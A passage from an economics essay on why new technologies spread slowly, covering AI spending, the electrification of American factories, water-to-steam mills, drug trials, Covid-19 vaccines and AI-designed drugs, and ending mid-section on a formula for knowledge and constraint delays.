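Companies adopting AI must also decide how much of their work to redesign, but few statistics measure what they spend on the redesign. The closest survey figure covers all spending on AI, including software, hardware, training and technical support. It comes from *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives in March 2026. The average was $2,068 per employee for 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025, which implies about $280 billion across private companies. More than half of the companies expected to spend no more than $200 per employee.

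Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that each dollar companies spent on computer and communications hardware in the earlier computer boom required at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and reorganisation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). Investment in reorganising work for AI appears to be growing more slowly than similar investment did in the 1990s, although official statistics may miss some of it. Lichtenberg wrongly describes the $280 billion as "intangible" spending, since it includes hardware.

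*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that the companies that gained most from AI redesigned their work instead of adding AI to existing routines. But McKinsey sells advice on this kind of redesign, and companies that were already successful may find redesigning their work easier to afford.

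## Capital turnover and the electrification of American factories

A badly planned cotton mill was still standing after its owner had learned how to plan a better one. American manufacturers had a similar problem a century later, when they owned thousands of sound factories built around steam engines. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. But electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machines in 1899, a little over half in 1919, and about 78 percent in 1929.

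Economists have studied the delay in electrifying factories more than any other, partly because a similar delay seemed to be happening with computers. They mostly accept the dates but disagree about the cause. One explanation is that capital turns over slowly, because owners replace buildings and machines only when they wear out or are no longer worth running. Another is that owners had become very good at running steam-powered factories and would have had to learn again how to run electric ones.

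### From shafts to wires

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how a steam-powered factory worked. One central engine turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. If a main shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

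At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use electricity from a dam upriver, but the shafts and belts between the motor and the looms stayed in place.

In the 1890s, engineers began to use "group drive", in which machines were divided into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive let an owner run one department while the others were shut, or put departments in separate wings that a shaft from the main building could not easily reach. "Unit drive" gave each machine its own motor, which made the shafts unnecessary. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but it did not become the most common method until around the 1920s.

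Fuel savings were a weak reason to switch. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so the saving was usually at most 0.75 percent of that cost.

The other benefits of removing the shafts were worth much more to owners than the fuel saving. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Overhead cranes could run where the belts had been. The rooms were lighter and cleaner, and machines no longer slowed down when a belt slipped. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings and probably left out some disappointments. But even a 5 percent gain would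 have been worth several times the fuel saving.

Crocker described these benefits about twenty years before most factories had them, so it is hard to blame the delay on engineers not knowing what electricity could do.

### When to abandon a working factory

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous when he compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity (David 1990). In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute factories' slow adoption of electricity before the 1920s largely to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants".

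Whether a factory owner should switch from steam to electricity depends on sunk costs, which are costs he has already paid and can't recover by selling what he bought. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run, including $60,000 in wages. An electric factory could make the same goods for $85,000, including $48,000 in wages, but interest and depreciation on the new building and machines would add $20,000, for a total of $105,000. A newcomer should choose the electric factory, because a new steam-powered one would add $15,000 a year to the $100,000 running cost, for a total of $115,000. The owner of the old factory should keep it, because he has already paid for it and its second-hand shafts would sell for little.

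If wages then rise by 60 percent and other prices stay the same, the old factory costs $136,000 a year and the new one $133,800. The owner should now rebuild. He had the same information before and after the rise in wages, so his wait was a constraint delay. (These figures are invented, and a real owner would also ask whether wages were likely to stay high.)

Real wages did rise by about this much. David and Wright report that industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to the general price level, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. More than a million Europeans a year had immigrated to the United States before 1914, but the First World War and then new laws stopped most of this immigration. The rates that regional power companies charged for electricity also fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17. Investment was high in the 1920s, so companies built many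 new factories and could design them for unit drive from the start.

Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Factories also needed less capital per unit of output in all but two of 17 industry groups, whereas in most of them they had needed more in the previous decade. Industries that electrified more tended to save more capital, as one would expect if electricity let owners build lighter factories without shafts and move work through them faster.

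But companies were also adopting Ford's assembly line, new ways of handling materials, and stricter hiring standards. David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and a high-wage labour market arriving together, and their figures can't show how much of it each would have produced separately.

David also argued that the new kind of factory could not spread widely until the country had enough architects and electrical engineers with experience designing one. The shortage was due partly to training time and partly to missing knowledge, because the first designers had to work out the details for one industry after another. Devine's example of how companies shared the few experts is the Detroit Edison Company, which from 1905 lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free, because the gains from unit drive were not automatic.

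### What manufacturers were still installing

If serviceable old factories were the main obstacle, companies should have chosen electricity whenever they added new capacity. We can check this roughly by multiplying Devine's totals for the power that drove factory machines by electricity's share of that power.

| Year | Total (millions of horsepower) | Electric share (percent) | Electric motors (millions of horsepower) | Steam, water and other direct drive (millions of horsepower) |
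|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | under 5 | under 0.5 | over 9.3 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | just under 25 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| 1919 | 29.4 | just over 53 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | about 78 | 33.7 | 9.5 |

Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers increased their non-electric power by about half. More than half of the power they added was non-electric. Many companies were buying new equipment and still not choosing motors, so old factories can't be the whole reason for the delay. From 1909 to 1919, nearly all the growth was electric, but non-electric power barely changed. It didn't fall until the 1920s, when it dropped by almost a third. The capital turnover explanation fits the years after 1909 much better than the decade before.

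Horsepower is an imperfect measure because a motor that turned an old shaft counts the same as one that replaced the shaft. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, since each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's hardest job. This extra capacity makes electricity's share in 1929 look larger than its share of the work.

Devine gives two good reasons why a company building a factory in 1905 might still have chosen steam. The first is that machine tools were designed for belts. In 1901, toolmakers generally did not build them to connect directly to a motor, and some tools worked only slightly better with a motor. Better steel made new designs possible, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their models to motors. But an engineer named Duncan complained that year that toolmakers needed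 to redesign their machines completely, for motors alone. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a "trend".

Direct-current motors could run at different speeds, which many machine tools needed. Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler, and didn't give off sparks, but they ran well at only one speed. They became more useful as factories bought specialised machines that did the same job all day. Devine can't tell whether the cheaper motors caused this specialisation or resulted from it.

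The other reason was the supply of power. In 1909, 64 percent of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity they generated themselves. A small company often couldn't afford its own generating plant. Power companies became a good alternative after they adopted alternating current, which could travel long distances cheaply, and steam turbines, which were cheaper than steam engines and had greater economies of scale. By 1919 power companies supplied 57 percent of the motor capacity. The change depended partly on inventing a good turbine, but companies also had to build the power stations, run the lines and merge small local systems into large ones.

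Even experts were slow to agree that unit drive was best. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric still thought it difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the details of the factory. One shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

### Owners who knew the old factories too well

Atkeson and Kehoe (2006), in *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, offer an explanation based on knowledge held within plants rather than on old buildings. In their mathematical model of an economy, plants build up this knowledge over decades, and an owner who closes a plant loses all of it.

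Every plant in the model has its own level of productivity, A. A manager opening a plant first spends a year preparing the best blueprint available, which sets the plant's starting productivity. Each year after that, A changes by a random amount. Young plants improve on average, which represents learning, though some don't. Blueprints for new plants also improve every year.

The owner then decides each year whether to carry on. If s is the plant's age, its value to him is:

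V(A, s) = max{0, d(A) − w + E[V(A′, s + 1)] / (1 + r)}

Here d(A) is the year's profit before paying the manager, w is the manager's wage, and the last term is the plant's expected value next year, with productivity A′, discounted at interest rate r. The owner closes the plant if continuing is worth less than zero. Better blueprints raise what a manager could earn by opening a new plant, so the wage w rises and plants with little know-how close first. Plants with a lot of know-how can afford the higher wage and survive for decades, so the new technology spreads along an S-shaped curve.

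Atkeson and Kehoe used plant size to infer how much real plants learn. In their model, capital and workers go wherever they are most productive, so a plant that learns also grows. In American census data for 1988, 20-year-old plants as a group employed more than seven times as many people as brand-new ones.

They then simulated the arrival of electricity. Until 1869, blueprints improve at a rate that makes output per hour grow by 1.6 percent a year. After that, they improve faster, which eventually raises growth to 3.3 percent. Plants with blueprints from 1869 or later take 46 years to produce half of all output. Electric motors actually took about 50 years from 1869 to provide half of factory power. The rise from 5 to 50 percent takes 19 years in the model and took about 20 in reality. Productivity growth also increases slowly in the model, reaching 2.3 percent a year in 1899–1929, compared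 with an actual 2.6 percent.

The match is impressive because they had not chosen the learning figures to fit the history of electricity. To find out how much depended on learning, they set average learning to zero, and the new technology then took only 4 years to reach half of output. But they had to make the random changes in productivity five times as large for this simulation to settle down, so the two simulations differed in more than learning. When they used other economists' much smaller estimate of learning, again with larger random changes, it took 6 years.

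### What the model leaves out

We can't conclude from the 46-year result that old know-how mattered more than old buildings, because the model has no sunk costs. In the model, an owner who closes a plant can use its capital elsewhere the next year without loss. Real owners could not turn a five-storey mill full of shafts into a one-storey electric factory. Adding this difficulty would presumably make the delay longer than 46 years, which would be too long, unless plants learn less than Atkeson and Kehoe estimate.

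A plant may grow because it finds more customers or can borrow more easily, not because it has learned. Other economists have measured learning by checking whether older plants produce more per worker, and they find little difference. Atkeson and Kehoe reply that their model predicts this, since a plant that learns will keep hiring until its output per worker is the same as other plants'. The reply is correct within the model, but it means that figures on output per worker can't confirm that the learning happened.

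The dates are also doubtful. The comparison treats every plant built after 1869 as electric and every earlier plant as powered by steam or water. But nobody seems to have driven factory machinery with an electric motor until 1883, and manufacturers were still adding non-electric power after 1899. Many electric plants were also old plants that had replaced their engines with motors. So the match between 46 and 50 years is partly a coincidence that results from how the comparison classifies plants.

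Still, the model gives a useful account of how knowledge can delay adoption. Owners put off building new plants because they have so much knowledge that is useful only in the old ones. They don't lack the latest science, since any manager can prepare the best blueprint. At the start of the transition, the average plant gets 2.23 times as much output from the same inputs as a new plant does on its first day.

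Better plans could have reduced this gap. In the model's faster-growing economy, better blueprints can raise productivity by at most about 2.6 percent a year, because some of the 3.3 percent growth comes from extra capital. Twenty-five years of such improvements would multiply a new plant's productivity by about 1.9 and bring it to around 86 percent of the average old plant's. Many owners would then switch at once, since most of the learning at the new plant would still be to come. Better plans could not close the remaining gap, because it reflects know-how that people gain only by running the plant.

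Atkeson and Kehoe also warn against assuming that every technology will take as long as electricity. If the old economy had been growing by 3.5 percent a year, owners would have replaced their plants more often, the average plant would have been only 17 percent ahead of a new one, and the change to the new technology would have been much faster. Computers would have spread as slowly as electricity for this reason only if more than half the workforce had been in organisations whose business practices were over sixty years old.

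### Water mills

Sunk costs are easier to study in the earlier change from water to steam, which required little reorganisation of the mill because a water wheel and a steam engine both turn a shaft. For *Gaining Steam* (2025), Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues collected about 80,000 census records of American flour and lumber mills from 1850 to 1880 and traced individual mills from one census to the next.

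New mills were about four times as likely to use steam as existing water-powered mills were to switch to it. At first, about 29 percent of new mills chose steam, while 8 percent of surviving water mills had switched. By 1880 both shares had risen by more than half, but the gap remained. Existing mills were less likely to adopt steam even though they tended to be larger, and steam was more useful to larger mills.

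The comparison between counties supports the same conclusion. Steam spread faster in counties where rivers offered less power and fewer owners had invested in water wheels and dams. Between 1850 and 1860, the number of mills in these counties grew by 22 percent more than in counties with better rivers. New mills accounted for this growth, while old ones closed at a higher rate.

Hornbeck and colleagues used these patterns to estimate a model of when mills open, close and change their source of power. They put the cost of switching from water to steam at about two months' revenue. Sunk investment in water power accounted for 93 percent of this cost, because a mill's dam and water wheel are hard to sell to another mill. All other switching costs, including any difficulty in adapting the building, came to only 1.4 percent of a year's revenue.

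They then simulated two extreme cases. Steam reached 30 percent of mills in 1854 if water mills could switch without any such barrier, and in 1877 if they could never switch. The real barriers caused a delay shorter than these 23 years, since real mills could switch at a price, and actual adoption was roughly halfway between the two cases. But the simulations show that sunk costs alone can delay adoption by many years, even in a simple industry where everyone knew about the alternative.

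Steam spread slowly even though few old mills survived for long, because many new mills also chose water. Only 2 percent of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that steam reduced the cost of each extra unit of output by 9 percent but had fixed operating costs three times as high, so water was often better for a small mill. If the mill later grew, its owner had less reason to switch to steam because it already had a dam and a wheel. Hornbeck and colleagues call this "recurring lock-in". In their model, owners foresee that they might be locked in and choose water anyway, so better information about steam would not have helped them.

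These mills look very different from the plants in Atkeson and Kehoe's model. In a version where the old economy grows by 1.5 percent a year, more than 98 percent of people work in plants that are at least 25 years old. The mill evidence and the model may both be accurate for different parts of manufacturing, since flour and lumber mills were small and short-lived, and the evidence is a count of mills rather than workers. But the mills make it harder to believe the model's assumption that nearly all the growth of steam after 1869 came from old plants getting better at using it.

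Hornbeck and colleagues doubt that many mill owners were unaware of steam, because having neighbours who used it did little to reduce the cost of adopting it. But steam-powered mills seem to have been more productive where steam was common, perhaps because more people nearby knew how to install and repair the engines. The evidence for this is indirect. Revenue grew faster in counties with poor rivers than the owners' private gains from steam can explain, and in the researchers' model the difference comes from such local benefits.

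An engine that was cheaper to buy could have avoided much of the delay. Hornbeck and colleagues simulated two invented technologies that would each end up with about half the market and were equally hard to switch to. One was expensive to buy and cheap to run, like steam, and took 16 years to approach its final share. The other was cheap to buy but more expensive to run, and it reached its final share in the first year because small new mills chose it immediately and never became stuck with the old technology. Reducing a technology's purchase price may therefore help it spread faster than reducing its running costs, even if both changes would save a large mill the same amount.

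### A 1925 factory in 1900

Suppose a manufacturer in 1900 had been given complete plans for a good factory of 1925, with proof that it worked. If his existing factory was in good condition, he would probably have kept it. Labour was still cheap, and the plans would not have changed what his old building cost to run.

A manufacturer about to build a factory would have gained much more, and many were in this position. Devine's figures show that capital in manufacturing rose by 86 percent between 1899 and 1909. But these manufacturers would have needed machine tools designed for motors. Toolmakers who also had the plans could have skipped years of redesign, though they would still have had to make new patterns, find better steel and equip their workshops. A large manufacturer could have generated its own electricity, but a small one would have had to wait for a power company to reach it.

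The horsepower figures allow a rough guess at the time saved. If manufacturers had chosen motors for all the power they added after 1899, and had kept everything they already owned, electricity would have provided half of factory power by 1909 instead of 1919. That would divide the nineteen years after 1900 about equally between knowledge delay and constraint delay. Ten years is probably a generous estimate for the knowledge delay, because it assumes toolmakers and power companies could have kept up. It also applies only to the spread of motors, because the productivity surge of the 1920s depended on high wages as well, and the plans could not have stopped the immigration that held wages down in 1900.

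Britain electrified its factories after American companies had solved many of the problems. It built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright think Britain caught up quickly because it could copy a developed technology without repeating the Americans' mistakes. Britain's quick catch-up is evidence of a knowledge delay in America, but British factories got the knowledge and a better supply of power at around the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. Japan's factories kept pace with America's from the mid-1920s, but Japan had used steam power for a much shorter time, so it probably had fewer old plants to replace.

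Britain copied American methods with less success. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, three times its prewar rate but far below the American rate in the 1920s. Real wages had jumped in Britain too, so expensive labour can't explain the difference. David and Wright suspect that schooling explains part of it. American employers could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines quickly, while in Britain the old apprenticeships were declining and nothing similar had replaced them.

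## Testing, approval, trust and skills

A manufacturer in 1900 could install an electric motor without anyone's permission, but a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator has reviewed the results of trials in people, which take most of a decade. Even after approval, patients may not trust the drug, or hospitals may have too few staff who know how to use it. Medicine is good for studying such delays because companies record when each trial starts and ends.

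### The stages of drug development

According to *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process*, scientists typically spend 4.5 years looking for a promising molecule and another year testing it in the laboratory and in animals. It then goes through three phases of trials in people before a regulator reviews the results.

The table below combines average times for 2011–2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* with approval rates from *Assessing the Financial Value of Decentralized Clinical Trials*. The numbers of people come from guidance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

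| Stage | Main question | People | Years | Chance of eventual approval at the start (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | 2.3 | 11.8 |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | 3.6 | 19.9 |
| Phase III | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe in a large group? | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 | 56.0 |
| Review | Do the benefits justify the risks? | None | 1.3 | – |

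These rates imply that of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, about 59 start Phase II, 21 start Phase III and 12 reach patients. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a lower estimate, with 7.9 percent winning approval.

Trials have not been getting quicker. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the clinical stage took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025.

### Time spent learning and time spent waiting

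A trial has to last long enough for the drug to work or fail. But companies also spend months signing up hospitals, getting permissions, finding patients and deciding whether to pay for the next trial, and nobody learns anything about the drug during that time. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, attributes the 2025 slowdown to longer trials, caused partly by recruitment, and to longer gaps between trials. The gaps grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs trials for drug makers.

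One current example is the Phase III trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring of the lungs) that Insilico Medicine designed using AI. The trial will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks each, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The first patient took the drug in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029, 37 months later, as the expected date for the main results.

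The last patient to join needs only 12 of those months, so recruitment must take up most of the other 25. If recruitment takes two years, each site recruits an average of one patient every three and a half months. Doubling the number of sites could save up to a year if the new ones recruited as fast. But shortening the 52 weeks of treatment would change what the trial measures, which is how much lung capacity patients lose over a year.

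People do learn something during the treatment period, often that the drug is ineffective or unsafe. *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process* cites a review of drugs that failed in Phase II or III, in which 56 percent failed because they didn't work well enough, 28 percent because they weren't safe, and only 5 percent for operational reasons.

Drugs that fail also take up most of the time. If they spend as long in each phase as successful ones, 100 drugs spend about 510 years in trials between them, and the 12 that reach patients account for about 110 of those years. So nearly four-fifths of the time goes to drugs that companies will never sell. (The true share is probably lower, because companies often stop a failing trial early.)

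This makes a trial both a knowledge delay and a constraint delay. Suppose a company knew from the start which 12 of its 100 drugs would work. It would drop the other 88, and patients who would have waited through three failed drugs for their disease would get the fourth much sooner. But the company would still have to put the 12 good drugs through trials, because the regulator wouldn't take its word that they work. If the company had the trial results as well, it could skip the trials too. So how much of the ten years counts as a knowledge delay depends on what it would take to persuade the regulator.

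Under accelerated approval, the FDA can rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and ask for more proof later. Drugs on this route tend to finish clinical development about three years sooner. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* finds that adagrasib, a lung cancer drug, went from its first trial to an application in 2.9 years, compared with a typical 7.2 years for new drugs for rare diseases. The risk is that a drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer.

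### The Covid-19 vaccines

Moderna, an American biotechnology company, settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use just over eleven months later, on 18 December, a week after it authorised a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech.

| Interval for Moderna's vaccine | Length | Why it was so short |
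|---|---|---|
| Genome to design | 2 days | Scientists had already learned to stabilise the matching protein of a related virus |
| Design to first volunteer | 9 weeks | Moderna could make any mRNA sequence in much the same way |
| First volunteer to start of Phase III | 19 weeks | Phases overlapped, and public money removed much of the financial risk |
| Start of Phase III to first result | 16 weeks | 30,000 people volunteered quickly, and the virus was spreading fast |
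| Application to authorisation | under 3 weeks | The FDA gave it priority and used an emergency standard |

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a piece of the virus. A company can switch to a new virus by changing those instructions, which is why the design took days. But most of the knowledge delay came before the pandemic. Researchers first injected mRNA into mice in 1990, and they spent much of the next thirty years learning to stop the body from reacting badly to it and to get it into cells.

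The length of the Phase III trial depended on how fast volunteers caught the virus. Half of them received a placebo, and Moderna needed about 150 cases of Covid-19 across both groups to judge reliably whether the vaccine worked. If 0.5 percent of the 15,000 people on placebo fell ill each month and the vaccine worked well, reaching 150 cases would take about two months. At 0.1 percent a month, it would take ten. The final count was 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 1 − 11/185, or 94 percent, of cases. Because nearly all the cases came from the placebo group, a better vaccine would hardly have changed how long the trial took.

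The FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of the volunteers. Trials of this size are too small to find every harm. If none of 15,000 people has a particular side effect, its true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 5,000, by a standard rule of thumb at 95 percent confidence. Doctors discovered in 2021, after millions of injections, that mRNA vaccines occasionally cause inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men.

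Proof in January 2020 that the vaccine worked would have made the trial unnecessary, but the doses would still have taken time to make. Moderna had never sold a product before, and doses were still scarce in early 2021 even though companies had built up production during the trials. Some of the practical limits turned out to come from missing information. Pfizer's vaccine at first had to be kept in special freezers at about −70°C, but in February 2021 the FDA allowed storage for up to two weeks in ordinary pharmacy freezers because new data from the company showed that the vaccine remained stable there.

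### A treatment for one infant

KJ Muldoon was born in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, a genetic disease in which the liver can't clear ammonia from the blood. About half of infants with the disease die early, according to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*. Researchers in Philadelphia developed a treatment for his particular mutation within six months and gave him the first of three doses in February 2025, according to *In vivo delivery strategies for therapeutic CRISPR genome editing*.

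The treatment uses a base editor, a molecule that changes a single letter of DNA. Tiny fatty particles carry the instructions for the editor into the liver, along with a guide that takes it to the right place in the genome. Researchers had already developed the particles and the general method, so most of the new work was choosing and testing an editor and guide for KJ's mutation. They also needed to make only enough for one small patient.

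The FDA took about a week to allow the treatment. It skipped the usual three phases of trials because it can permit an unapproved treatment for a seriously ill patient who has no good alternative. Waiting was dangerous for KJ. But a vaccine goes to healthy people, most of whom would be fine without it for another month, so it makes sense to demand far more evidence before approving one.

In the seven weeks after his first dose, KJ could eat more protein and doctors halved his medication, with no serious side effects. Almendro and Kassim (2025), in *Making the impossible possible*, conclude that the case shows doctors can use personalised gene editing safely and effectively, but one child with a short follow-up and no comparison group is too little evidence for that. Researchers made the treatment in six months, but doctors will have to treat more children and wait to find out how often such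 treatments work and whether they cause harm years later.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

The FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The three candidates below have gone furthest.

| Drug and disease | What AI did | Trials | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | Phase III, 693 and 1,108 people | Clear or almost clear skin at week 16 in 69–71 percent, against 11–13 percent on placebo |
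| Rentosertib, lung scarring | Chose the target protein and designed the molecule | Phase IIa, 71 people; Phase III, 320 people | Over 12 weeks in Phase IIa, lung capacity rose 98 mL on the top dose and fell 20 mL on placebo |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Two Phase III trials, 786 people each | Expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. RTTNews' *Takeda's Zasocitinib Shows Superior Skin Clearance In Phase 3 Psoriasis Trial* (2026) reports that the drug also beat deucravacitinib, an approved pill that works in a similar way, in a direct comparison. But zasocitinib is a doubtful example of an AI drug, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics simulations and targeted a protein that scientists already knew about. Nimbus's head of research told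 an interviewer that he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug".

Rentosertib fits the label better. Its results are encouraging, but Insilico divided the 71 patients among several doses and a placebo, so each group was small. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that finding and refining the molecule took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years. The first human trial began in 2021, and one of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after Phase III starts, if all goes well, which would mean 2029 or 2030. AI would then have saved about three years out of thirteen, all of them before the first trial.

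Other candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, got no further than an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit.

AI-discovered drugs seem to do well in Phase I and about as well as other drugs in Phase II. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of 24 had passed Phase I by the end of 2023, compared with an industry rate of 40 to 65 percent. Even if those 24 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69 to 96 percent. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that companies decide for themselves which drugs to call AI-discovered and supplied many of the results, so the sample wasn't random. Roland's newer figures for small companies are similar, with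 75 percent of AI-enabled drugs passing Phase I and no advantage in Phase II.

About 40 percent of the AI-discovered drugs passed Phase II. Investment analysts at PitchBook consider this an improvement on the industry average of 29 percent, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, but the sample was too small to show that AI-discovered drugs do better. Insilico's own chief scientific officer told City News Service that AI drugs had not yet shown a higher success rate in trials.

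*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, which AI can predict from chemistry. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps the patient, which depends on how the disease works. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Michael Levitt said at a 2026 conference that researchers had good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

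Some companies are trying to build such models. A start-up called BioinvestGPT predicted the outcomes of several large trials before anyone knew the results and got five of the first six right, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11 percent of the time, so six trials are too few to show whether the predictions are reliable. If they are, they could save companies from starting trials that would fail. A regulator would need a much longer record before accepting a prediction in place of a trial.

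### Trust

After a regulator approves a drug, people still have to choose to take it. Every American adult could get a Covid-19 vaccine from 19 April 2021, and at about that time the country was giving more than three million doses a day. By July it was giving about half a million. President Biden wanted 70 percent of adults to have at least one dose by 4 July, but only 67 percent did, and reaching the target took another month. Doses were plentiful by then, so the remaining delay was mostly due to people not going to get one.

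Surveys by KFF, an American health research organisation, suggest that these people had different reasons. In December 2020 about 39 percent of adults said they would wait and see how the vaccine worked for others, and by June 2021 only about 10 percent still said so. The share who said they would definitely refuse it stayed at about one in seven.

Many of those who waited seem to have wanted to see what happened to people they knew, which a trial report couldn't tell them. By the counterfactual test, waiting for that information is a knowledge delay, but nobody could have given it to them in advance. For those who always refused, more evidence seems to have made little difference, so their refusal is closer to a constraint. The surveys can't perfectly separate knowledge delays from constraints, since some people who said they were waiting may just have had trouble getting time off work.

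### Skills

If ten people can operate a new machine and industry needs ten thousand, the delay depends on how fast they can train the rest. If each skilled person can train one other in a year, the number doubles every year, so it takes ten years to train enough people. The early shortage of engineers who could design an electric factory was partly due to this kind of delay.

An easier design can help in two ways. If operators of the same machine need only three months of training, the ten doublings take two and a half years. If the machine does the difficult part itself, most users need hardly any training.

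Building expertise into a device can reduce the skill its users need, as happened with the defibrillator, which restarts a heart with an electric shock. A shock helps only with certain heart rhythms, so users of early models had to know how to read a heart trace. Automated models read the rhythm themselves and tell the user what to do. In a 1999 experiment by Gundry and colleagues, eleven- and twelve-year-olds who had never used one took an average of 90 seconds to give a dummy a shock, compared with 67 seconds for ambulance crews. Engineers took years to build the experts' knowledge into the machine, but they only had to do it once.

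A simpler machine usually does less. An automated defibrillator, for example, can't treat the many patients whose hearts need something other than a shock, so it reduces the need for trained crews but doesn't remove it.

### Are the largest sectors held back by rules?

The economist Eli Dourado argues that AI may do little for growth because rules and politics, not a lack of technology, hold back the economy's largest sectors. Housing is expensive mainly because of limits on what people can build on their land. Energy and transport projects wait for permits. In health, he cites an estimate that the cost per patient of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000, and blames most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry. AI could transform the media, but the media make up only about 2 percent of world output. He points out that computers and smartphones were impressive too, yet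 productivity has grown slowly except between 1995 and 2005.

His argument is strongest for housing. Suppose a city allows 1,000 new homes a year and buyers will pay $500,000 for each. If a robot cuts the cost of building a home from $200,000 to $100,000, the city still gets 1,000 homes, buyers still pay $500,000, and landowners get the savings.

In energy, engineers can sometimes design around the rules, though perhaps not on a large scale. German households can hang small solar panels on a balcony and plug them into a socket without a planning application or an electrician. They had registered more than a million sets by 2025, though Germany had also relaxed its rules to make the sets easier to install. At no more than 0.8 kilowatts each, a million sets make up less than 1 percent of the country's solar capacity.

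Rules and habits can change quickly when people think the need is urgent. In March 2020, British researchers took nine days to get from a draft plan to the first patient in RECOVERY, a trial of Covid-19 treatments. The trial used short forms and recruited in ordinary hospitals across the country. By June it had compared more than 6,000 patients and found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. This supports Dourado's view that most trials don't need better technology, and shows that the delays he describes can be shortened, although most diseases don't create such urgency.

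Dourado's argument works less well as an explanation for why there are so few good drugs to approve. About 80 percent of drugs that reach Phase II never win approval, and most late failures happen because the drug doesn't work or isn't safe. If the FDA approved every good drug on the day it received the application, patients would get those drugs about 1.3 years sooner, but they would still have nothing for diseases scientists don't understand.

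## How much a delay shrinks when only its knowledge part is removed

Faster research, like faster approval, usually can't save more time than the step originally took, and it often saves less. The amount saved depends on whether the other delays come after the research, run alongside it, or depend on when it ends.

### One delay after another

Suppose people spend K years learning what they need to know, and then C years building factories, training staff and getting approval. If an AI makes the knowledge work s times faster, then:

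new lag = K/s + C

The whole process becomes (K + C)/(K/s + C) times faster. However large s is, this speed-up can't exceed 1 + K/C. With 25 years of knowledge delay and 15 of constraint delay, the results are:

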